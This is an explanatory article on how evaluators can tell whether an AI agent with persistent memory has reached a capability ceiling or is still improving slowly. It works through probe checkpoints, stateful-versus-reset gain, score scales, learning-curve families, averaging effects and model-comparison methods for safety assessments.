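# Telling a Capability Plateau from Slow Continued Growth in AI Agents

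## What it means to say that an agent has stopped improving

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program, or harness, gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model chooses (running code, searching files, writing to a database) and returns the results until the model finishes. Many agents now keep notes, skills, files or learned parameters from one task to the next. An agent with this persistent memory may do better on its thousandth task than on its first. Its test scores may rise for a while and then seem to stop rising. The agent may have reached a limit, or it may still be improving too slowly for the tests to show it. People use "plateau" for both cases, and for other claims.

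### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the use of frozen models in most deployed agents to the cost and complexity of continually updating those numbers. An agent's behaviour can still change while its weights are frozen, because the model responds to the text it receives and the harness can add stored material to that text. In the design that *Memento-Skills* describes, the agent reads a relevant skill from its store, acts on the task through the frozen model, and then uses the feedback to write a better version of the skill back into the store. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that repairs a program that mishandles a boundary condition, records a rule for such repairs in ordinary language, and retrieves the rule when the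 same kind of fault comes up again.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts this in general form. Write θₙ for the model's weights at stage n, sₙ for the state that the harness keeps, and eₙ for the experience available to learn from. Learning is then an update

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

If the model is frozen, the right-hand side reduces to (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so anything the agent learns must be stored in s. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, places this kind of learning between learning within a single session, which is lost when the session ends, and learning that changes the weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows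 how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Storage-based learning is already available commercially. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that keep memories as files, which developers can export or roll back to an earlier version. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory, so an agent can change between sessions without doing any new work.

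*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses that an agent keeps the gains from stored notes only while it continues to receive them. This is a weakness for anyone who wants durable learning, but it makes measurement easier because an evaluator can remove the notes and see how much of the improvement remains.

### Checkpoints, probes and gain

To track how an agent changes as it gains experience, an evaluator saves the agent's memory at several points, called checkpoints, and tests the agent at each one. The evaluator uses the same test tasks each time, called the probe set, because tasks in deployment vary in difficulty and a rising success rate may only mean that the tasks got easier. The evaluator does not show the agent its results on the probe set.

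An experiment that deliberately gave an agent its results shows why they need to be held back. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran a customer-service agent through the same 97 banking tasks four times. Without memory, its success rate stayed flat across the four rounds. When the agent could store lessons drawn only from whether it had got each task right or wrong, its success rate over all rounds was 1.6 times that of the memoryless agent. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, the rate was 2.6 times that of the memoryless agent. This is good evidence that memory alone can change what a frozen model achieves. But the feedback was about the same tasks the agent then repeated, so the results are little evidence of how it would do on new ones. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

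A test can change an agent even when it gives the agent no feedback. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of Mem0, an off-the-shelf memory system, on 50 fixed questions. In its default mode, Mem0 also wrote to memory during the test, and small differences appeared before the agent had any training experience. An evaluator can avoid this by testing a copy of the memory and then discarding the copy.

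A rising probe score still does not show that memory caused the rise. For that the evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks in a stateful condition, with its accumulated memory, and in a reset condition, with that memory removed. The gain is the difference:

gain(t) = stateful score(t) − reset score(t).

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines gain this way because a strong system that learns nothing can still outscore a weaker one that is learning. Anything that makes a task easy or hard for a given system affects both scores and cancels out. With frozen weights and a fixed probe set, the reset score should stay level apart from noise. If it moves by more than that, something other than memory has changed, perhaps the provider's model or the way a tool works. Commercial figures seldom come with such a comparison. Anthropic cites Rakuten's 97% cut in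 first-pass errors for its memory product, but without a reset run, we can't tell how much of the cut the memory produced.

"Reset" needs a definition. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes between switching off writing, switching off reading and clearing the store. It also warns that the stateful condition may carry conversation history or tool state as well, in which case we can't tell what caused a positive gain.

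Gain can also rise and then fall. In the Mem0 tests, the average gain was +7.1 percentage points after 64 training dialogues, −10.4 after 128 and −13.9 after 256, so the agent ended up performing worse with its memory than without it. These averages come from only three orderings of the dialogues. Pooling them with a second batch of three reduces the early gain to +3.2 points, but the later losses remain large.

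The running example is a hypothetical agent whose evaluators save a checkpoint after every 100 deployment tasks and test each checkpoint on 200 probe tasks. Over 20 checkpoints, or 2,000 deployment tasks, its stateful score rises from about 30% to 48% (about 60 solved probes to 96), and the last few scores are close together. If the reset score has stayed near 30%, the final gain is about 18 percentage points. Someone looking at the chart says the agent has plateaued.

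### Four claims behind one word

The speaker may mean any of the following:

1. The tests detected no growth.
2. Growth is slower than some stated rate.
3. A finite ceiling exists, a value that capability approaches but does not pass however much experience the agent gathers.
4. Capability will stay below a danger threshold.

Whether an agent has stopped improving matters to a safety assessor because a developer may defend its release with an inability argument, which holds that the agent is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. If the agent keeps learning, that argument also needs the claim that it will stay below the danger threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks developers to state when they will re-evaluate and under what conditions their case stops holding, because otherwise the case "degrades silently" as the system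 changes.

Each claim on the list can be true while the next one is false. Suppose the running agent scores 48% at both of its last two checkpoints. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each score and about 5 points for the difference between them, if we treat the scores as independent. The tests have detected no growth, but their results are also compatible with growth of five points per hundred deployment tasks, far above a limit of, say, one point. Reusing the same probes usually reduces the uncertainty, but two checkpoints are still very little evidence.

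Suppose capability is measured by time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon is 60 minutes after 2,000 deployment tasks, and every doubling of experience adds 10 minutes. The next 100 tasks then add about 0.7 minutes, and each later hundred adds less. If an assessor set the limit at one minute per hundred tasks, growth is below it and will remain so. But the horizon still reaches 90 minutes after 16,000 tasks, and with enough experience it will pass any given level.

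An agent with a real ceiling of 120 minutes still crosses a danger threshold of 90 minutes on its way there. A ceiling may also apply to only one configuration of the agent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes that performance saturates when a resource runs short, such as storage space or the amount of memory the agent may read per query, and that adding more of that resource raises the saturation point. Only partial measurements support this hypothesis, but if it is right, an operator could raise a well-established ceiling by buying more storage.

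However, the claims cannot simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. If the earlier agent that adds 10 minutes with every doubling is retired after 10,000 tasks, its horizon ends at about 83 minutes, below the 90-minute threshold, although its curve has no ceiling. A safety claim therefore does not require a ceiling if it specifies how much experience it covers. An agent with a ceiling can also still be improving quickly today. Pacchiardi and colleagues list among the open questions for evaluators whether a system's capabilities can grow indefinitely and, if not, what extreme values they could reach. The extreme value matters more to an assessor than whether a limit exists.

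### Why the scale matters

A percentage score cannot pass 100. It must flatten as it gets close, even if the ability underneath keeps rising at the same pace. The usual correction is the logit transformation, which replaces a success rate p by the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and as p approaches 100% the logit grows without limit. Suppose an agent's ability rises by exactly one logit per 1,000 deployment tasks:

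| Deployment tasks | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability (logits) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The first thousand tasks add 23 points to the score and the last thousand add about one, or roughly two more solved probes out of 200. The agent's score levels off, though by construction its ability never slowed. Asawa and colleagues express gain as a share of the possible gain above the reset score to compare different kinds of task, but this doesn't solve the problem because that share also has a maximum.

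The limit at 100% cannot explain why the running agent flattens at 48%. Scores are most sensitive to changes in ability near the middle of the range, and the whole rise from 30% to 48% is about 0.77 logits. A gap in the difficulty of the probes could produce a false ceiling there. Suppose that 96 of the 200 probes are easy and the other 104 are ten logits harder, and that the chance of solving a probe depends on ability minus difficulty through the same curve as before. An agent whose ability is 4 logits above the easy probes scores 47.3%. If its ability rises by 2 logits, enough to take an agent from 50% to 88% in the table, it scores 48.8%. If its ability rises by 4 more, it scores 74%. Taking the logit of the overall score would not have revealed the early growth, since 47.3% and 48.8% are close together on that scale too. To detect it, the evaluator needs probes of intermediate difficulty.

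A time horizon has no upper limit, because there can always be a longer task. But any actual set of tasks has a longest one, and an estimate beyond that length is an extrapolation. Equal steps in minutes, or in logits, also may not be equal steps in capability. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an ever steeper curve on a linear one.

The choice of scale affects the four claims differently. A claim that growth is below a stated rate has no definite meaning unless the scale is specified, because stretching the axis changes the rate. Whether capability crosses a danger threshold does not depend on the scale, provided that the scale preserves the order of abilities and marks the threshold at the same ability. A claim about a ceiling needs more care because a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage, will show a ceiling whether or not the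 agent has one.

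## Curves that level off and curves that keep rising

The slowdown in the running agent's score is weak evidence of a ceiling, because growth can keep slowing forever and still pass every level. The agent that added 10 minutes to its time horizon with each doubling of experience grew this way. Whether a curve levels off depends on how quickly its growth rate falls. For the curves people usually fit to learning data, the math is simple enough to do by hand.

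Let y be capability on whatever scale the evaluator chooses, t the amount of experience, and y′ the growth rate, the slope of the curve at t.

### Four curves and their growth rates

| Curve | Formula for y | Growth rate y′ | Ceiling | Plot that gives a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | r·y·(1 − y/K) | K | ln(y/(K − y)) against t |
| Exponential approach | A − D·e^(−kt) | k(A − y) | A | ln(A − y) against t |
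| Logarithm | a + b·ln t | b/t | none | y against ln t |
| Power law, c above 0 | a + b·t^c | bc·t^(c−1) | none | ln(y − a) against ln t |

In the logistic, K is the ceiling, m is the experience at which y reaches half of K, and r sets the steepness. The growth rate is r times the level already reached times the fraction of K that remains. Growth speeds up until m, where it peaks at rK/4, and then slows because the shrinking room outweighs the rising level. The scores that rose from 50.0% to 99.3% while ability rose by one logit per 1,000 tasks were the upper half of a logistic with K = 100%.

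Data from well before the midpoint m are almost useless for estimating the ceiling K. While y is small, the curve is close to K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt), and for the same growth rate r, a high ceiling reached late can give the same K·e^(−rm) as a lower ceiling reached early. The two curves are then nearly identical until the lower one starts to fall below exponential growth.

The exponential approach has no slow start. A is the ceiling, D is the gap below it at t = 0, and k is the rate at which the gap closes. Growth is proportional to the gap, so each equal-sized batch of tasks closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, and the gap halves each time t increases by ln 2/k (about 0.69/k). Such a curve would arise if deployment offered a fixed stock of useful lessons, each with the same chance of turning up in any hundred tasks. The share of lessons the agent has not yet encountered would then fall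 exponentially.

In the logarithmic curve a + b·ln t, a is the value at t = 1, and each doubling of experience adds the same amount, b·ln 2. The growth rate falls as 1/t, so the agent needs ten times as much experience to gain a point at t = 1,000 as at t = 100. The formula is undefined at t = 0, so evaluators often use ln(t + 1) instead.

In the power law, a is the starting level, b is the size of the experience term at t = 1, and the exponent c sets how fast returns diminish. If c is between 0 and 1, growth slows, but each doubling of t adds more than the last, by a factor of 2^c. At c = 1 the curve is a straight line.

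The last column of the table is hard to use when there is a starting level to subtract or a ceiling to measure from, because the evaluator must first guess that value. *Some notes on fitting data* (Deserno, 2004) illustrates the usual advice with noisy points from y = 2x³, which lie along a straight line on log-log axes, with a slope equal to the exponent. That example has no added constant, so nothing has to be guessed. If the guess for the ceiling A is too high, a true exponential approach no longer gives a straight line. The plotted gap flattens towards the end, much as it would if the agent were approaching a higher ceiling more slowly.

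### Two curves called a power law

People also use "power law" for a curve with a ceiling:

y = A − D/t^c, with c above 0.

Here A is the ceiling and D is the gap at t = 1. The growth rate is cD/t^(c+1), which falls faster than 1/t. Each time the gap halves, the agent must multiply its experience by 2^(1/c), which is 32 when c = 0.2. Researchers have also fitted a log-sigmoid to the scores of language models during training. This curve is a logistic with ln t in place of t, and it closes the last part of its gap in the same way.

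The best-known power law of learning shows how easily the two get confused. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in the collection *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition*, proposed that the time a person needs for a fixed task falls as a power of the number of trials:

T = B·N^(−α).

Suppose the time per trial follows the power law T = BN^(−α), where B is the time on the first trial, N is the trial number and α is a positive exponent. As N grows, T approaches zero, while speed, 1/T = N^α/B, rises without limit. If a task takes 60 minutes at first and α = 0.3, the thousandth trial takes about 7.6 minutes and the millionth just under one, so speed rises from 1 task per hour to 7.9 and then 63. But if part of the task always takes 5 minutes, regardless of practice, speed cannot exceed 12 tasks per hour. To tell whether an agent's learning has a ceiling when a report says it "follows a power law",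 the reader therefore needs to know the measure, the sign of the exponent and whether the formula includes a constant term.

### The sign of one exponent

A single formula covers both power laws and the logarithm:

y = a + b(t^c − 1)/c, with b above 0.

Statisticians call (t^c − 1)/c the Box–Cox transformation of t. Every curve in the family passes through y = a at t = 1 with slope b. The exponent c determines how the curve bends.

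If c is above 0, rearranging gives (a − b/c) + (b/c)·t^c, which is the unbounded power law. If c is below 0, write it as −|c|. The formula becomes

y = (a + b/|c|) − (b/|c|)·t^(−|c|),

which is the bounded power law with ceiling a + b/|c|. At c = 0 the formula divides zero by zero, so we need its limit. Since t^c = e^(c·ln t) = 1 + c·ln t + (c·ln t)²/2 + …, subtracting 1 and dividing by c leaves ln t + c(ln t)²/2 + …. As c shrinks to 0, only ln t survives, and y = a + b·ln t.

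For every value of c, the growth rate is y′ = b·t^(c−1). When c is negative, the total growth from t onwards is finite and equals b·t^c/|c|. When c is zero or positive, it is infinite. Within this family, the agent therefore has a ceiling exactly when c is negative, which means its growth rate falls faster than 1/t. For example, the remaining improvement is limited if the rate falls as t^(−1.2), but unlimited if it falls as t^(−1) or t^(−0.8).

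This suggests another plot, which does not require guessing the ceiling. It shows the logarithm of the growth between successive checkpoints against ln t. Any member of the family gives a straight line of slope c − 1, so a slope steeper than −1 points to a ceiling. The exponential approach lies outside the family and gives a curve that falls more and more steeply, with slope −kt. The logistic behaves the same way well past its midpoint. The drawback is noise, because the differences between neighbouring checkpoints are small relative to their errors.

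A negative c close to zero matters very little in practice. For example, if a time horizon starts at 30 minutes with b = 6 and c = −0.01, and t counts hundreds of tasks, the ceiling is 630 minutes, but the agent would need 2^100 hundreds of tasks to get halfway there. It passes 60 minutes after about 16,900 tasks, compared with about 14,800 if c were 0 and there were no ceiling, so an assessor with a threshold at 60 minutes gains almost nothing from knowing the sign of c.

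The estimate of c also depends on where the evaluator begins counting experience. An agent may start with notes copied from an earlier deployment. If those notes are worth t₀ of experience, the true growth rate is b(t + t₀)^(c−1), and the slope on the plot at t is (c − 1)·t/(t + t₀). Suppose c is −0.2 and t₀ is 5, or 500 tasks. At 2,000 tasks the slope is −0.96, so an evaluator who ignored the copied notes would estimate c as 0.04 and wrongly conclude that the curve has no ceiling. The error shrinks as the agent gains new experience.

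### Four curves through one agent's scores

The following curves are constructed illustrations, not fits to any real agent. All of them roughly match the running agent's record, with t in hundreds of deployment tasks and y in percentage points:

- E = 48.5 − 20e^(−t/6), an exponential approach with its ceiling at 48.5.
- H = 30 + 39.9(1 − t^(−0.2)), a bounded power law with its ceiling at 69.9.
- L = 30 + 6 ln t, a logarithm.
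- P = 30 + 21.9(t^0.2 − 1), an unbounded power law.

H, L and P belong to the one-parameter family, with c equal to −0.2, 0 and 0.2.

| Deployment tasks | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 31.6 | 39.8 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| H | 30.0 | 41.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| L | 30.0 | 39.7 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
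| P | 30.0 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 48.0 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 71.3 |

Between 100 and 2,000 tasks, all the curves stay within about 2.7 points of each other, or between five and six solved probes out of 200. This gap is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 3.5 points. At 20,000 tasks, the lowest and highest curves are almost 23 points apart.

At 2,000 tasks, the four curves differ proportionally more in growth rate than in level. Their growth rates, in points per hundred tasks, are 0.12 for E, 0.22 for H, 0.30 for L and 0.40 for P. If the assessor's limit is one point per hundred tasks, all four curves drop below it before the 800th task and stay below it, even though only E and H have a ceiling.

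Suppose next that the danger threshold is a score of 60%. The agent crosses it after about 7,500 tasks on P, 14,800 on L and 106,000 on H, and never crosses it on E. H crosses the threshold even though it has a ceiling, but an operator who retires the agent after 50,000 tasks would not see this happen. On H the agent covers half the distance from 30 to its ceiling of 69.9 by 3,200 tasks and nine tenths of it only after ten million, so nobody watching would ever see the curve go flat at 69.9. When people picture a plateau on a chart, they usually picture something like E, which covers nine tenths of its 20-point rise by about 1,400 tasks.

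Another way to compare the curves is to ask how many points each doubling of experience adds:

| Tasks | 100 to 200 | 200 to 400 | 400 to 800 | 800 to 1,600 | 1,600 to 3,200 | 3,200 to 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| H | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| L | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| P | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

With each doubling, H's gain shrinks by about 13% and P's grows by about 15%. E's gain grows at first and then collapses. The running agent's 20 checkpoints fully cover only the first four columns, where E is still adding several points per doubling. E's distinctive drop comes in the fifth column. An evaluator's choice among the four curves on such data depends on how they weigh fit against flexibility, and the standard criteria for doing so can lead to different choices.

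L and P also reach 100%, P after about 130,000 tasks and L after nearly 12 million. A percentage score can't go any higher, so both curves can describe it only over part of the range.

### When an average has a different shape from its parts

A probe score is an average over 200 tasks, and evaluators often average again over several runs of an agent. Averaging can change the shape of a curve. In the standard example, averaging curves that each approach a limit exponentially produces a power law.

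Suppose that the chance of solving probe i follows A − D·e^(−kᵢt). The probes share the same A and D but have different rates kᵢ, perhaps because some call for lessons that turn up every day and others for lessons that turn up once a month. Let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Its shape parameter s and scale parameter θ give it a mean of sθ and a variance of sθ², and its density at k is

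k^(s−1)·e^(−k/θ) / (Γ(s)·θ^s),

where Γ(s) is the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. To average the curves we need only the average of e^(−kt):

∫ e^(−kt)·k^(s−1)·e^(−k/θ) dk / (Γ(s)·θ^s) = ∫ k^(s−1)·e^(−k(t + 1/θ)) dk / (Γ(s)·θ^s).

Both integrals run from 0 to infinity. The one on the right has the standard value Γ(s)/(t + 1/θ)^s. The two Γ(s) cancel, and what remains is 1/(θ^s·(t + 1/θ)^s), or (1 + θt)^(−s). The average score is therefore

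A − D(1 + θt)^(−s).

This is a bounded power law, with experience counted from slightly before the start. The probes with high rates come close to their ceiling early, and after that the slow ones produce nearly all the growth. The rate at which the average closes its gap therefore keeps falling, although each probe's rate stays constant. With s = 1 and θ = 1, a probe at the mean rate has only 0.005% of its gap left by t = 10, while the average over all probes has 9% left.

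Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, prove this result for students whose error rates fall exponentially. They also show that only a gamma distribution of rates gives exactly this power function, because averaging takes the Laplace transform of the distribution, and no two distributions have the same transform. Likewise, the average stays exactly exponential only if all the rates are identical. Other distributions still come close to a power law. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum κ, the remaining error averages (1 − e^(−κt))/(κt), which soon becomes indistinguishable from 1/(κt). Rates with a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, also lead to an exponent of −1. Three very different populations of learners can therefore give nearly the same averaged curve, so one cannot identify the population from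 the average alone.

Murre and Chessa simulated learners with noise-free exponential curves over 20 learning episodes, averaged the curves, and fitted both a power function and an exponential to the average. They did this 1,000 times for each group size. With more than a few learners in the group, the power function fitted better, even though every learner's curve was exponential. For small groups, the exponential fitted comparably well only when the learners' rates were nearly identical.

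E and H may therefore be compatible accounts of how the running agent learns. If each probe approaches a common ceiling exponentially, as in E, the average can still follow a curve very like H, provided that many probes have rates close to zero. Those rates matter for extrapolation. If the slowest of the 200 probes has a rate above zero, the average must eventually close its gap exponentially, though this may happen only far beyond the last checkpoint.

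Averaging in this way does not remove or create a ceiling. If all the parts share a ceiling, so does their average. Murre and Chessa's analysis leaves out differences in ceilings, which may matter more to a safety assessor. A test might contain ten kinds of probe in equal numbers, nine of which have stopped improving while the tenth rises by 4.2 points with every doubling of experience, as L does. The overall score then rises by 0.42 points per doubling, less than one additional solved probe out of 200. If the tenth kind is the dangerous one, the nearly flat overall score hides the growth that the assessor is looking for. Plotting each kind separately would show that growth, but each curve would be based on fewer probes and therefore be noisier.

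Not every shape changes. The average of several logarithms is again a logarithm, since averaging aᵢ + bᵢ·ln t just averages the two constants.

A related distortion arises when each item has a threshold. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) describes this in human memory, where the share of items a person recalls depends on how memory strengths are distributed around a recall threshold. The percent-correct curve therefore need not match the rate at which individual memories fade. The same holds for learning. If probe difficulties follow a bell curve, an ability that rises at a constant pace produces an S-shaped score curve.

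### The dispute over human practice

Psychologists have argued over the same curves for decades, with far more data than anyone has on agents. Newell and Rosenbloom called their power law "ubiquitous". They attributed it to a 1926 study by Snoddy, in which people traced a maze while watching their hands in a mirror, and they collected examples to show that it holds for all kinds of practice, not only motor skills. In each example, plotting the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of the trial number gave a "more or less" straight line. Earlier work on learning curves had considered exponential, hyperbolic and logistic functions, and a long 1978 review had dismissed the log-log form altogether.

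The choice between an exponential and a power law mattered to Newell and Rosenbloom because the two imply different accounts of how people learn. Under an exponential law, each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining time, while under a power law that fraction shrinks as α/N, where N is the number of trials, so something in the learner must be slowing down. Newell and Rosenbloom explained the slowdown by "chunking", in which people combine familiar patterns into larger and larger units. Larger units save more time but come up less often, so learning slows.

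Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) disputed the power law. They reported that individual people's practice curves are exponential, which would mean that the power law results from averaging over people who learn at different rates. Simulations by R. B. Anderson in 2001 also supported this explanation, both for exponential curves and for several other shapes, and Murre and Chessa's proof followed in 2011. In *Rule Learning and the Power Law*, 14 people and a computer model of learning did the same task, and a smooth power law appeared only when the data were averaged over the people.

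The averaging argument is strong, but its supporters sometimes overstate it. It shows that averaging exponential learners can produce a power law, but not that every power law arises this way, as Murre and Chessa acknowledge. One of Newell and Rosenbloom's plots, from Snoddy's data, shows a single person, so differences between people cannot explain its power-law shape, though differences between items might. A student who learns some words faster than others can have a power-law curve, and so could a single item whose features are learned at different rates. Sampling error also tends to favour power-law fits.

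In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) accept that averaging produced the early support for the power law. But they point out that some data clearly violate an assumption shared by the power law and the exponential, that improvement slows steadily from the first trial. They compared the laws using methods that allow for differences in the laws' flexibility, and the results favoured a delayed exponential in a clear majority of experimental paradigms. Under that law, people improve slowly at first, then faster, then with diminishing returns.

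None of this shows which curve is right for an agent, which learns by adding text to a store rather than by practising a movement, but it does make any single default hard to justify. Flat stretches at the start of a record also call for caution. If growth follows a delayed exponential, an evaluator who stops testing during the slow phase will see little growth when nearly all of it is still to come.

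## Choosing between fitted curves

Neither theory nor the record of human practice singles out one curve for an agent, so an evaluator has to fit several to the same checkpoints and compare them. The comparison starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observed scores if a given curve were true. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors of known size σ, then

−2 ln L = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/σ² + constant,

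where yᵢ is the score at checkpoint i and ŷᵢ is the height of the curve there. Fitting a family of curves means finding the member with the highest likelihood, written L̂. The family with the highest L̂ is not automatically the best choice, because extra parameters let a curve follow the noise. The logarithm a + b·ln t has two parameters, and the exponential approach has three.

### Four ways to compare two curves

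| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| AIC (Akaike information criterion) | 2k − 2 ln L̂ | Which fitted curve would best predict a fresh set of scores at the same checkpoints? |
| BIC (Bayesian information criterion) | k ln n − 2 ln L̂ | Which family is more probable, given the data and a vague default prior? |
| Leave-one-out score | Σ ln p(yᵢ given all the other scores) | Which family best predicts one missing score from the rest? |
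| Bayes factor | p(y given M₁) / p(y given M₂) | By how much should the data change the odds between families M₁ and M₂? |

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of checkpoints. Lower AIC and BIC values are better, as are higher leave-one-out scores.

A curve fits the scores used to fit it better than it would fit new ones. On average, each parameter adds 2 to this difference, measured in −2 ln L, so AIC adds a penalty of 2k. BIC adds ln n per parameter, or 3.0 for 20 checkpoints. The leave-one-out score needs no parameter count, because the evaluator refits the curve n times, leaving out a different score each time, and sums the log-probabilities of the omitted scores. With many checkpoints, it usually ranks curves as AIC does. For the Bayes factor, the evaluator averages each family's likelihood over a prior distribution for its parameters instead of taking the maximum.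 BIC gives a rough approximation without the prior, in which a BIC difference of d corresponds to a Bayes factor of about e^(d/2).

Suppose the running agent truly follows E, the exponential approach to a ceiling of 48.5%, and each of its 20 scores has an independent standard error of 3.5 points. The closest logarithm, 30.6 + 5.9 ln t, stays within a point of E at every checkpoint, and its misfit adds only 0.33 to −2 ln L. With noisy scores, the exponential will fit better by about 1.3 in −2 ln L on average, because its third parameter gains about 1 by fitting the noise. This advantage must exceed 2 for the exponential to have the lower AIC and 3.0 for it to have the lower BIC, so the criteria disagree when it falls between those values. Both will usually favour the logarithm, which has no ceiling, even though the agent has one. At the average advantage, the BIC difference corresponds to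 odds of only 2.3 to 1 for the logarithm, so an evaluator can avoid misleading readers by reporting the margin along with the winner.

### Why a high R² settles little

R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for. In a record that rises by 16 points, most of the variation is the rise, and any smooth rising curve accounts for most of that. If the agent's scores fell exactly on E, the best-fitting logarithmic curve would still have an R² of 0.99, and even a straight line would have an R² of 0.85.

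*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which R² was a poor guide to later scores. The researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the weights according to a reward for each answer. One run used mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. The researchers fitted two curves to the scores up to training step 200: a log-sigmoid, which has a ceiling, and a straight line against the logarithm of computing time, which has none. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computing time.

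Across five benchmarks and two runs, R² on the early scores was between 0.84 and 0.99, and the values for the log-sigmoid and the straight line never differed by more than 0.04. In the mathematics run, the log-sigmoid had the higher R² on four of the five benchmarks, but the later scores followed the straight line more closely. In the run with coding problems, the later scores levelled off and the log-sigmoid tracked them better, even on a planning benchmark where the straight line had the higher R². With only one run of each kind, the experiment can't show which curve is generally right, but it shows that the curve that fits the early scores slightly better can predict the later ones less well.

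### Predicting the checkpoints that come later

A missing score in the middle of a record has neighbours on both sides, and any smooth curve that passes near them will pass near it too. The leave-one-out score is therefore a weak test of whether growth continues. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, add that it is too optimistic about forecasts, because scores from after the missing point help to predict it. They recommend leaving out the future instead. The evaluator fits each curve to the first i checkpoints, predicts the next M, and adds up the log-probabilities of what actually happened:

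Σ ln p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊ₘ given y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to N − M.

N is the total number of checkpoints, and L is the smallest number of checkpoints from which the evaluator will forecast. With N = 20, L = 10 and M = 5, the running agent's record yields six forecasts, the first covering checkpoints 11–15 and the last covering checkpoints 16–20. They overlap, so they provide far fewer than six independent tests. Because the score uses probabilities, a curve with wide error bands is penalized less for a miss than one that made the same prediction with bands that were too narrow.

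Which data to leave out of the fit depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023) distinguishes predicting how new patients will respond to a drug, which calls for leaving out whole patients, from predicting the later responses of patients already under observation. Similarly, an evaluator with several runs of an agent should leave out whole runs to predict how a newly deployed copy will learn, but only the later checkpoints of an existing copy to predict whether that copy will keep improving.

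Later checkpoints are a better test because curves that nearly coincide over the first 2,000 tasks separate there. But a forecast tests a curve only as far as the held-out scores reach, so accurate predictions over the next 500 tasks are only weak evidence that the curve will hold over the next 50,000.

### An interval for the ceiling

A single best estimate of a ceiling hides how many other ceilings fit almost as well. A profile likelihood shows them:

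1. Choose a series of ceilings, from about the level already reached to far above it.
2. Fix the ceiling at each value in turn and refit all the other parameters.
3. Plot how far the log-likelihood falls below its overall maximum.
4. Keep every ceiling for which the fall is less than 1.92. These form an approximate 95% interval.

The number 1.92 is half of 3.84, which a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) typically uses 20 values for the plot and notes that the interval's coverage is approximate and becomes accurate as data accumulate.

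*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) distinguishes three shapes of likelihood profile. If the likelihood falls quickly on both sides, the interval for the parameter has two finite ends. If it is flat everywhere, the data carry no information about the parameter. In the third case, which matters most here, the likelihood falls below the cut-off on the low side but levels off above it on the high side, so the interval has a lower end and no upper one. For an agent, this would mean that the data rule out low ceilings but do not establish that a ceiling exists.

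The interval for the ceiling depends on the family of curves. If 20 scores again lie exactly on E, each with a standard error of 3.5 points, the exponential approach gives an interval from about 45% to about 76%. As its ceiling rises without limit, this curve approaches a straight line, which fits the scores too badly to fall inside the interval. A bounded power law approaches a logarithm instead, and its log-likelihood falls by less than 0.2, so it gives no upper limit below 100%, the end of the scale. An evaluator should report the interval for every family that forecasts acceptably, because the 76% limit comes partly from assuming that the gap closes at a constant rate.

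Fitting software often prints a standard error such as "62 ± 6" instead of a profile. It calculates this error from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) shows an example where the curvature gives a finite interval although the profile does not.

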